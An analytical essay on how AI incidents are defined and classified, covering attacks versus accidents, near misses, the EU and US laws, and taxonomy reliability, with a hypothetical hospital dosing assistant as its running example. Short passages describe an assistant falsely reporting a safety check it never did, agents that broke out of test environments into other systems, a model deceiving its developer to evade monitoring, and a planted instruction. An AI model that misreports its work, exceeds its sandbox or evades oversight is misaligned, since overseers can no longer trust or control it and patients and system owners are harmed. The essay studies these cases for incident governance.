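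He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind because its makers can build in every other kind of flaw. But his categories do not always follow the maker's intent. He imagines the Islamic State correctly building an AI to enforce its version of religious law, and puts this under "by mistake" because people in the West would consider the result malevolent. The label reflects an outsider's disapproval rather than an error by the designers' own standards, as it does for the censorship software that he and Scott later counted as a failure. Engineers would at least separate the Islamic State example from a bug, since they already distinguish deliberate but nonmalicious faults from slips.

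Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on the safety of advanced AI divides risks into four classes. In *misuse*, a user gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In *mistakes*, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where no single one is at fault. This classification is clearer than the common rule because it identifies the user, the developer and the system separately, but it requires an investigator to find out what the system knew.

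The *International AI Safety Report* groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, both in its first edition and in its second, from February 2026. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the 2025 edition defined safety broadly enough to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and defined security as resilience to technical interference. The report therefore uses intent to separate malicious use from malfunctions, but not to separate safety from security.

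| Version | Yampolskiy | Google DeepMind | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reward ignores drug interactions | By mistake, before deployment | Mistake | Malfunction |
| B: a new clinic writes percentages | By mistake, before or after deployment | Mistake | Malfunction |
| C: somebody plants an instruction | On purpose, after deployment | Closest to misuse, though the attacker is not the user | Closest to malicious use |
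| D: the assistant falsely reports a check | By mistake, before deployment | Mistake, or misalignment if the assistant knew it had not checked | Malfunction |

The schemes mostly agree on A and B. They were not designed for C, because a person who corrupts somebody else's assistant is neither its developer nor its user. NIST's axes describe that attacker much better. The schemes divide on D because DeepMind's classes depend on whether the assistant knew its report was false, and it may only have been repeating a habit from training.

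### When an AI agent breaks in

This problem became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. If no person intended the break-ins, the owner of one of those systems would still have to deal with an intruder, as after an ordinary hacking. But NIST's glossary defines an attack as malicious activity, and it is not obvious who the malicious party would be in that case.

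The common rule would make this an accident, since no human intended the harm. Microsoft's 2019 lists also support that classification, because they require an attack to involve an adversary trying to subvert the AI system, and in this case the AI system subverted other systems. The agents broke into those systems without any person intending them to, whereas the people who copied the credit-risk model did so intentionally but broke no access rule.

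The three schemes that specify intent in more detail give different answers:

- Yampolskiy would probably classify the break-ins as "by mistake", because he reserves "independently" for systems that change themselves. The stage is unclear, since the agents were in testing but had already affected the outside world.
- DeepMind's answer depends on what an agent knew. If it took an outside system for part of the test, it made a mistake. If it recognised that its developers would object and carried on, it was misaligned.
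- The *International AI Safety Report* would treat the agents' behaviour as a malfunction, and it discusses loss of control under that heading. But it covers cyberattacks under malicious use, which is where the owner of the other system would probably look first.

DeepMind's distinction matters to a developer because clearer boundaries in the test might prevent a mistake but not a deliberate violation. But it is hard to apply, because two agents could take the same steps, one out of confusion and the other knowingly. An investigator could read the reasoning an agent wrote down while working, but this may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of why it acted.

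Classifying an incident by the direction of harm doesn't depend on what the agent knew. When an agent harms another organisation's system, the agent's developer has a safety problem because its system harmed the outside world, while the owner of the harmed system has a security problem because something outside harmed it. Both descriptions are correct, and each organisation can use its own to identify what to repair.

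Whether to call the event an attack depends on why somebody is asking. To punish a person, a court will normally need evidence of what that person intended or neglected, and calling the event an attack could suggest a culprit who does not exist. The comparison with Eve is more useful for planning defences, because an agent that looks for another route when one is blocked behaves like Eve, whatever it knows or wants. A defence that works against random faults may fail against such an agent, so designers of test environments should plan for the worst case, as they would for a human intruder.

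A hospital could apply this by asking two separate questions on its incident form: did anyone mean to cause the event, and did the cause involve a search for ways past a safeguard? The first question would allow "unknown" as an answer, which staff would probably need often, since many of the risks in MIT's repository have no clear statement of intent. For version B, both answers are no, because the clinic wrote its notes without regard to how the assistant would read them.

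In version D, nobody meant the assistant to lie, but training may have involved a search of this kind, because mentioning a check was enough to satisfy the graders. Rewarding the word "checked" is like relying on Alice's checksum, because the assistant can write the word without checking anything. Comparing the answer with a log the assistant cannot alter is closer to using a secret key.

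## Must harm have happened? Incidents, near misses and hazards

The hospital must also decide which events to record on its incident form. Its assistant recommends about 36 tenfold overdoses a year, and nurses catch all but about two. A caught overdose is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some organisations that track AI incidents would record it, while others record only events that hurt someone.

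*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both kinds of event as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the field still divided. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", whereas most definitions written for policymakers require actual harm.

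### What near misses add

Near misses are far more common than injuries and often have the same causes. Aviation authorities collect reports of aircraft that came too close together, even if everyone landed safely, so that they can learn without waiting for a collision. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

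The hospital could learn faster this way. Suppose a software update doubles the assistant's error rate. Over three months, the hospital should then see about 18 overdoses on its screens instead of 9. Without a change in the error rate, chance would produce an increase that large in fewer than one in 100 three-month periods. If the hospital recorded only injuries, it would expect 0.18 in three months instead of 0.09, and about five in six such periods would pass without an injury even at the doubled rate.

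This assumes that nurses report what they catch. A nurse who corrects a dose and moves on leaves no record, and a campaign to encourage reporting could double the count without any change in the assistant. Automated monitoring can't fully replace nurses' reports either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

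### Why some count only actual harm

A record full of near misses can draw attention away from people who have already been hurt. In the hospital example, only one overdose in 100 injures a patient. If 1,000 similar hospitals reported every overdose, a regulator would receive 36,500 reports a year, of which 365 would involve an injury. Pownall and Kanayama had a related worry when they suggested that companies prefer to talk about risks rather than harms. But AIAAIC, the group Pownall founded, also counts events that "potentially" cause harm as incidents if they become public.

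The other argument is that a company needs to know when the law requires it to report, especially if it can be fined for failing to, and it is easier to establish that someone was injured than that someone could have been. Almost any wrong dose could have hurt somebody if enough other things had gone wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about severity, which is that authorities could receive many reports that require no action if reporting did not focus on serious incidents.

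Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of a record, so one definition doesn't have to serve both. A hospital needs records of near misses to find faults early, while a court that has to punish a failure to report needs a clear rule for which events had to be reported.

### The OECD's definitions

The OECD uses separate words for actual and potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024) drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws to write the definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, and discussed their drafts with many experts and government delegates.

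| Term | Definition, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm | An overdose makes a patient ill for a day |
| Serious AI incident | The same, but the harm is death or another serious harm | An overdose kills a patient |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope | Overdoses across a region overwhelm its hospitals |
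| AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident | A nurse catches an overdose |
| Serious AI hazard | The same, but it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | A nurse catches a dose that would have killed |

Four kinds of harm count towards an incident: injury to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible to count towards a serious incident.

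These definitions don't depend on intent or technical failure. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so an injury is an incident whether it results from version C's planted instruction or version B's misread percentages. An incident can also happen before anyone uses the system, for example if training a model infringes copyright.

The weak point is "hazard", because Perset and Aranda use it for both near misses, which are over, and conditions that could still cause harm. Suppose the supplier fixes the assistant so that it can read percentages. The overdose that was caught last month can no longer lead to harm, but it stays on the list as a hazard, next to faults that nobody has repaired. Anyone who used the list to plan repairs would need an extra column to show which dangers remain.

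In 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework for incidents and hazards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four existing resources. They kept those that appeared in at least three and added others that supplied essential details. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and countries remain free to decide how to respond to a report.

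A definition that covers near misses is of little use unless somebody reports them. When Perset and colleagues wrote, the OECD's monitor took its cases from news outlets, though the OECD planned to accept submissions from the public. Journalists will probably hear about a patient's death, but they have little reason to write about a dose that a nurse corrected. A low number of hazards in such a monitor would therefore be very weak evidence that few near misses had occurred.

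### Three meanings of "hazard"

The OECD published its definition when two others were already in use, one from the standards bodies ISO and IEC and one from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. These definitions lead to different answers for version B.

| Body | What "hazard" means | The hazard in version B |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | A potential source of harm | The assistant's tendency to recommend tenfold overdoses |
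| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Each overdose that hurts nobody |
| MLCommons | A category of dangerous content | None, because the tested categories do not cover dosing errors |

If asked how many hazards the assistant produced last year, three specialists could truthfully give different answers of one, about 36 and none. The first two answers differ less than they seem to, because the OECD's definition includes circumstances as well as events. Perset and Aranda add that elements of a system's design, training and operating context can be hazards, so an OECD specialist could also list the assistant's tendency as one.

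The definitions also differ once a patient is injured. For ISO and IEC, the hazard remains after causing harm, so the engineer's job is to remove it. For the OECD, that event has become an incident. The guide's term *hazardous event*, an event that can cause harm, fits a near miss better than *hazard* does. A hospital that exchanges records with others should use "near miss" for the caught overdose and keep "hazard" for whatever could cause the next one.

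### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident*, and laws in California and New York define a *critical safety incident*. The European definition applies to AI systems in general, and providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents. The American laws apply to *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
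|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or bodily injury from a loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | The same as California |
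| Does potential harm count? | No, though a breach of rights needs no further injury | Only for certain deception by a model | The same as California |
| Is a causal link required? | Yes, direct or indirect | Yes, except for the deception category | The same as California |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The *weights* are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training.

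The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. None of these is a serious incident unless it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. The Commission also reads the fundamental-rights category narrowly, so only significant, large-scale interference with those rights has to be reported.

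Its draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. The quoted phrase helps with the problem of preemption. Even if a faulty pump would soon have killed the patient anyway, that particular death still depended on the overdose. The guidance also seems to compare the malfunctioning assistant with one that worked properly. If so, it would not help the supplier in version A to show that the hospital's doctors often miss the same drug interaction.

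A doctor or nurse who acts on an AI system's mistake does not necessarily break the causal link. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image and leads a physician to choose the wrong treatment. But the guidance excludes incorrect use and user errors that are unexpected. A supplier might blame the nurse who failed to notice the overdose, and the hospital could reply that the error was quite predictable because nurses miss one in 20.

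The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting rules. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How two states narrowed their laws

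*California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

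An earlier version of the bill covered more events without harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that, to address opponents' concerns, some categories were narrowed to incidents "that actually result in harm". As a result, stealing a copy of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems would probably count as one only if the agents injured someone, caused harm from a catastrophic risk or met the test for deception.

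New York's definition changed in a similar way. An earlier text from the New York State Senate counted the theft of weights or a critical failure of controls as a *safety incident* if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's four categories instead. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the act in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

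New York kept a stricter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. A developer may therefore have to report before it is sure that anyone was injured. The duty does not extend to near misses, so a developer that knows nobody was injured usually does not have to report.

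In both states, a developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Here too, potential harm affects the deadline for reporting an event that already meets the definition.

The narrower definitions are easier to enforce, but they seem a poor fit for catastrophic risks. A hospital can learn from one injury how to prevent the next, but when the harm is the death of more than 50 people, much of the purpose of collecting evidence is to prevent the first case. Stolen weights are a particularly good candidate for reporting because a developer can establish a theft without guessing what might have happened next. The deception category shows that legislators accepted the argument for reporting before harm occurs in one case.

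### The overdose given and the overdose caught

Suppose version B's overdose reaches a patient, who suffers kidney damage and has to stay in hospital. On another day, a nurse notices the same mistake and throws the syringe away.

| Definition or law | Given, and the patient is injured | Caught by the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Harm from an existing hazard | No harm, but the hazard remains |
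| OECD | Serious AI incident | AI hazard, and a serious one if grave injury was plausible |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident (near harm) |
| AIAAIC | Incident, if it becomes public | Incident, if it becomes public |
| EU AI Act, definition | Serious incident | Not a serious incident |
| EU AI Act, reporting duty | Probably none, if the assistant is a medical device | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, definition of "incident" | Incident | Incident |
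| California and New York | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The injury meets the EU AI Act's definition, but if the assistant is a medical device under EU law, the Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because medical-device law already has its own reporting rules. As the European Commission notes, that law defines an incident to include any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, so a caught overdose can qualify. A hospital that looked only at the AI Act could badly misjudge its duties.

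The American laws probably cover neither event, because one misread percentage is not a catastrophe or, in the ordinary sense, a loss of control. Version C is harder to classify. If the assistant ran on a frontier model and a stranger's instruction made it injure a patient, someone could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, and neither law defines "loss of control". Version D's false report of a safety check would not meet the deception test, because it misled a pharmacist rather than the developer and did not increase any catastrophic risk.

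### Cases that remain unsettled

Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins. Four in five of the hospital's overdosed patients suffer no injury. Under the OECD's definition, these overdoses would still be hazards unless the patients were harmed in some other way, so an incident would not necessarily begin when the drug enters the patient's body.

The Commission's draft counts medical treatment given to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment, such as an antidote, as serious harm to health. A patient who recovers fully because a doctor acted quickly may therefore have suffered a serious incident. The hospital expects about 0.37 injuries a year and about 1.5 overdosed patients who escape injury. If all the injuries were serious, and half of the patients who escaped did so only because of such treatment, the number of serious incidents a year would triple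 from about 0.37 to 1.1. Counting such treatment seems sensible, since emergency treatment is itself a burden on the patient, but it means that even a test of actual harm includes some harm that doctors prevented.

Another unsettled question is how to count a recurring failure. All 36 overdoses in version B come from one gap in training. If the hospital records one incident, its total stays the same whether the gap affects five patients or 500. If it records 36, a single fault may dominate its statistics and make unrelated problems look unimportant. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows the hospital to count the overdoses as one incident but does not require it. The hospital could avoid the choice by opening one record for the fault and listing each overdose and the patient's outcome beneath it.

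It is also unclear when an incident ends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the Commission's reporting form could mean the day somebody repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. In version B, the supplier might correct the software on Monday while a patient remained on dialysis for months, so two hospitals could report very different durations for the same event.

People also disagree about how much mandatory reporting should cover. Sidhu and colleagues cite work from CSET that proposes requiring reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses. Supporters of broad reporting argue that small harms can add up to severe harm, but broad reporting also makes more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. Nobody has yet shown which definition leads to better prevention, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to validate definitions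 as an open problem.

The counting problem could also decide a legal case. California and New York both set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, arising from "a single incident", but neither law defines "incident" on its own. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, attacked 60 hospitals over a month and seriously injured one patient at each. The attacks would pass the threshold of 50 people only if they counted as one incident.

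## Can one taxonomy serve everyone?

Suppose the 60 hospitals attacked by one AI agent all report it, but one files its report under "integrity violation", another under "malfunction" and a third under "physical harm". A regulator could easily miss the connection between the reports, and shared categories would make it clearer. The case for letting the categories differ is that each records something somebody needed to know, such as what the attacker achieved or which patients need treatment.

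The largest attempt at a shared scheme is the AI Risk Repository, a public database kept at MIT. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI risk repository* that it contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They argue that people cannot easily coordinate a response when they use one word for different problems or different words for the same problem. An earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), adds that a company with no standard list is more likely to publish a safety plan that omits some risks. It also describes the method in detail, using a version of the database with 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks.

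### Finding the frameworks

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for papers on AI that mentioned a framework, taxonomy or review together with risk, harm or hazard. The search and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 papers. Two researchers screened these using a program that learned from their decisions which papers to show them next. They stopped when several conditions were met, including 50 irrelevant papers in a row, and left 9,343 papers unread.

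With this shortcut, the researchers nearly missed an important paper. They already knew of four papers the search should find, but the program had placed one of them several thousand papers down the queue. They switched to a different model, which found it within two papers. A few relevant papers may remain unread, but the second model makes it less likely that many do.

They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Suggestions from experts added 22 more by March 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists another nine.

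Slattery and colleagues excluded anything not in English and any classification that covered only one kind of risk, one industry or one place. Their repository therefore combines general schemes. A taxonomy devoted to attacks, such as NIST's, does not seem to qualify, so a security team would still need a separate attack taxonomy.

Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined "risk", and their definitions differed. One defined it as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, and another as the impact of uncertainty on objectives. Such differences remain when all the categories are collected in one place, and two entries that both mention "privacy" may still describe different harms.

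### Two taxonomies instead of one

Slattery and colleagues built their scheme using *best-fit framework synthesis*. They chose an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the collected risks with it, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories were stable. This is faster than starting from nothing, but the final scheme keeps some of the perspective behind the original taxonomy.

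Slattery and colleagues found that no single scheme would work, because some frameworks sort risks by how, when or why they arise and others by the particular hazard or harm. For example, they came across the categories "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" and "Noisy Training Data". Neither fits inside the other, because noisy data can result from a mistake or from sabotage, and people can make many mistakes that have nothing to do with data. The team therefore made one taxonomy of causes and one of domains, which users can combine.

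The taxonomy of causes began as Yampolskiy's matrix of how AI becomes dangerous. After three rounds of changes it had three axes. The preprint gives these shares:

| Axis | First option | Second option | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action caused the risk? | Human, 39% | AI, 41% | 20% |
| Intent: was the outcome expected? | Intentional, 34% | Unintentional, 35% | 31% |
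| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,390 of the 1,612 risks in this way. Another 135 had too little information to classify, and 87 did not meet their definition of a risk.

"Intentional" is unusually broad here and covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even without malice. If a company automated a job and expected its staff to lose work, their unemployment would count as intentional. The percentages describe how people write about risks, not how often bad events happen. Still, anyone who wants to divide all AI risk into attacks and accidents would need more information to place the 31% of published risks with no clear intent.

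The taxonomy of domains began with the six areas that Weidinger and colleagues had used for language models. Many risks had no place there, especially failures of AI systems themselves, so Slattery and colleagues added a seventh. The domains are now:

- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
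- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

These contain 24 subdomains. The frameworks in the preprint covered eight of them on average, and the broadest covered 19. A regulator who relied on one typical framework would overlook two-thirds of the subjects that others had raised, which is a strong argument for having a common list to check against. The typical framework is not necessarily defective, though, because Slattery and colleagues built the 24 subdomains from all the frameworks together, and a guide to language models may have good reason to omit, say, the environmental impact of data centres.

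The domains overlap, as Weidinger and colleagues' areas did, so the coders had to choose the one that seemed most relevant to each risk. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues do not report how often a second reviewer would have made the same choice.

### Would two people choose the same category?

Pooled records are reliable only if staff at different hospitals would put the same event in the same category. Researchers test this by having two or more people classify the same items separately. The percentage on which they agree can mislead, because even people who choose at random will agree sometimes. *Kappa* corrects for this:

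$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers decide whether a software fault caused each of 100 overdoses. In both scenarios below, they disagree on 12 overdoses, and each reviewer says "yes" to six of those.

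| | Both say yes | Both say no | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes are evenly mixed | 44 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Nearly all are software faults | 84 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |

The reviewers disagree equally often, but kappa is much lower in the second case because two people who each say "yes" 90% of the time would usually agree by chance. A low kappa may therefore mean that the reviewers often disagree, or that nearly all the items belong in one category.

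*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test on AI incidents. The researchers classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by the harm to the child, the harm to wider society and the main failure behind each incident. Two coders independently classified a random sample of 150. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle missing answers, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. The researchers follow a convention that values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so they treat their findings about failures as provisional.

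Coders probably agree more about harm because news stories usually describe what happened to a child but may include little about the software. The gap between 0.73 and 0.67 is small enough, on 150 incidents, that it could be due to chance. But the coders' largest disagreements also support the explanation that reports leave out information they need. They had trouble distinguishing violations of a setting's norms from violations of formal rules, and improper use from malicious use. The second distinction depends on someone's intent, which coders often cannot determine from a report.

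Part of the difficulty is that coders must choose one main failure. In one incident, software at an American school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues recorded a reliability failure, but the school also had no step for a person to check the alarm before the police acted. A second coder who chose the missing check would have understood the event just as well. If the form had allowed both answers, the two coders might have agreed.

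The coders also marked cases where the reports did not confirm harm but a serious outcome was plausible. Kappa for this judgement was only 0.58, which gives some support to the argument that actual harm is easier to establish than potential harm.

A narrower question might produce better agreement than a broad category. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ask analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The hospital could ask, "Among patients for whom the assistant recommends a dose, how many receive a tenfold overdose each year?"

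They had people judge whether reported incidents matched two such questions, one about injuries involving autonomous vehicles (three judges) and one about chatbots (four judges). The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. For vehicles, agreement was higher on each part of the question separately, with a kappa of 0.67 on whether the incident involved the right subject and 0.80 on whether the right kind of event had occurred. An incident had to satisfy both parts, so a disagreement about either could change the result. These averages are rough because there were so few judges, but they suggest that precise wording alone does not produce close agreement.

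*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build a taxonomy of 12 broad and 47 narrower categories from 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, and to assign the posts to those categories. For each of 60 posts, two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct. They agreed with each other on 43 posts (71.7%), with a kappa of 0.309.

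That kappa looks poor partly because both researchers thought most of the labels were right. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of the posts. Gwet's AC₁, a statistic that is less sensitive to one answer dominating, is 0.645. Still, the researchers disagreed about 17 posts in 60. They were also checking labels that the model had already chosen, which is probably easier than picking from 59 categories without help.

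### When agreement is not enough

When people consistently sort cases into the same categories, it shows that they understand the categories in the same way. Whether the categories are useful depends on what someone wants to do with them. For example, two clerks could sort overdoses by day of the week and agree every time, but the hospital would learn little about how to prevent overdoses.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared OWASP's ranked list of security risks with public records of incidents. They used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate categories, corrected the totals for the models' estimated errors, and ranked the categories by frequency. They then compared this ranking with one by about 29 security practitioners.

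The two rankings of the 17 categories that the researchers could measure had a weighted kappa of 0.20, a measure of agreement that counts small differences in rank as less serious than large ones. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. This figure does not measure how well people agree when they label incidents.

The practitioners ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth. Ranked by incidents, misinformation came second and prompt injection about twelfth. The rankings could both be right, because companies know prompt injection is dangerous and defend against it, which should reduce the number of successful attacks. A list meant to warn developers also needs to include threats too new to have a record. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, so they have a reason to prefer this explanation, though they openly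 state that the two rankings agree only weakly. The published list gives three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners and one quarter to the incidents.

The models placed 2,394 incidents, about 36%, outside all 20 OWASP categories. These included hiring tools that discriminated and face recognition that identified the wrong person. They are real harms, but they do not involve a weakness in a language model. A developer who wants to secure a chatbot can leave them out, but a regulator who used the same list for all AI incidents would miss more than a third of this collection.

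The candidate categories also overlapped. For example, a fake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as use of AI as a weapon, or as a way to bypass safety controls using images. Some categories were also much harder for the models to apply than others. The models were right about 93% of the time when they labelled an incident as prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they labelled one as a weakness in the numerical representations that models use to search documents. If a hospital compared the raw totals for these two categories, the result would mostly reflect the models' mistakes.

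### Different questions about the same events

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, including government officials, researchers and bank staff. They found no universal taxonomy, and the interviewees' ways of thinking about risk varied as much as their jobs. Many wanted to know which harms were increasing, but a taxonomy cannot show this without a measure of how much people use the systems.

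US reports of crashes involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell by about two-fifths. Better crash categories would not have revealed this fall, because calculating it also requires the distance driven.

People use taxonomies for different purposes, which is a good argument against making everyone use one set of categories. They can still keep their records in one place and label each event under several sets. The AI Incident Database already does this, with labels for harms and technical failures as well as for MIT's causes and domains. Simon Mylius generated the MIT labels automatically.

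Somebody has to maintain these labels as the schemes change. The database's description of MIT's taxonomy refers to 23 narrower domains, but MIT now has 24. The numbers can also change meaning. In the preprint, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses them. If a hospital stored only "4.2" for a scam, a later reader could take it for a cyberattack, so the hospital should store the category's full name and the scheme's version.

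### Translating between schemes

Another option is for each group to keep its own taxonomy, with a mapping between corresponding categories. Such a mapping can show what a taxonomy leaves out. Rowe and colleagues compared the categories they had derived from Reddit posts with MIT's 24 subdomains and judged that theirs covered 13 fully, eight partly and three not at all: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The Reddit posts also produced categories that MIT's taxonomy lacks, such as grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion.

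Two researchers made these comparisons separately and agreed on 21 of the 24 (kappa 0.79). Their agreement on posts was much lower, probably because definitions are clearer than people's accounts of their problems. People can therefore agree on which categories correspond but still apply them inconsistently to events.

A mapping also cannot recover details that the original labels left out. MIT puts most attacks on AI systems into one subdomain, while NIST divides them by the attacker's goal. Converting NIST's labels to MIT's is easy, but a hospital that had filed 40 attacks under MIT's label would have to reread every report to find out which ones violated privacy.

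Putting different sources into one scheme can still reveal a great deal. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses MIT's domains and a taxonomy from DeepMind to compare what developers warn about, what researchers warn about and what has gone wrong. The developers' warnings came from *model cards*, documents that describe a published AI model and its limits. The researchers' warnings were the 967 risks then in MIT's repository, and the events were 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

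Developers said very little about risk. Of 461,181 model cards, 64,116 had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. Most still had the template's placeholder text asking the developer to fill them in. Removing copies and near-copies left 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards.

The developers who described risks wrote mainly about technical limits, safety and bias, which account for over half of the harms in the incident records. Academic frameworks put more emphasis on governance, effects on society and people's control over their lives, which together account for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Neither developers nor researchers paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the records. Rao and colleagues suggest that these depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict. A hospital choosing a model should therefore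 not assume that fraud is unlikely because the model card doesn't mention it.

The incident records come largely from news reports, and a journalist can report a scam more easily than a gradual loss of human control. A warning in a model card also describes a kind of event that might happen many times or never, while each incident in the database is an event reported to have happened. A category's share of the warnings measures attention, so one should not expect it to match the category's share of incidents exactly. The comparison therefore does not show that researchers worry about the wrong things.

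The mapping itself added some uncertainty. Rao and colleagues used a language model to assign the categories, and on MIT's risks it matched the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were reasonable. For example, one risk was that somebody would use a fully working system for a purpose its creators never intended. The model put this under malicious actors, while MIT's coder had put it under system safety. When a scheme's categories overlap, the overlap also causes problems for people using that scheme to compare others.

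### Recording relationships

A *formal ontology* goes further than a mapping by defining types of things and the relationships between them in a form that a computer can check. For version B (the new clinic's percentages), the hospital could record that a note activated a gap in training, that the gap led to a wrong volume on the screen, and that the wrong volume injured a patient. The fault, the failure and the harm would be separate, linked entries, so nobody would have to choose just one of them to classify the event.

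If the ontology had a rule that every attack must have an adversary, the computer would also reject a record that called version B an attack without listing an adversary, known or unknown. It could find every injury that began with a fault present before release, even if different hospitals had recorded the fault and the injury under different names.

This takes more work than choosing a label and does not remove the disagreements. Somebody still has to decide whether the gap in training or the clinic's unusual notes caused the overdose. The coders who disagreed about failures in the incidents involving children would probably disagree about these links too. An ontology makes such a disagreement easier to find, because two records that differ in one link can still match in everything else.

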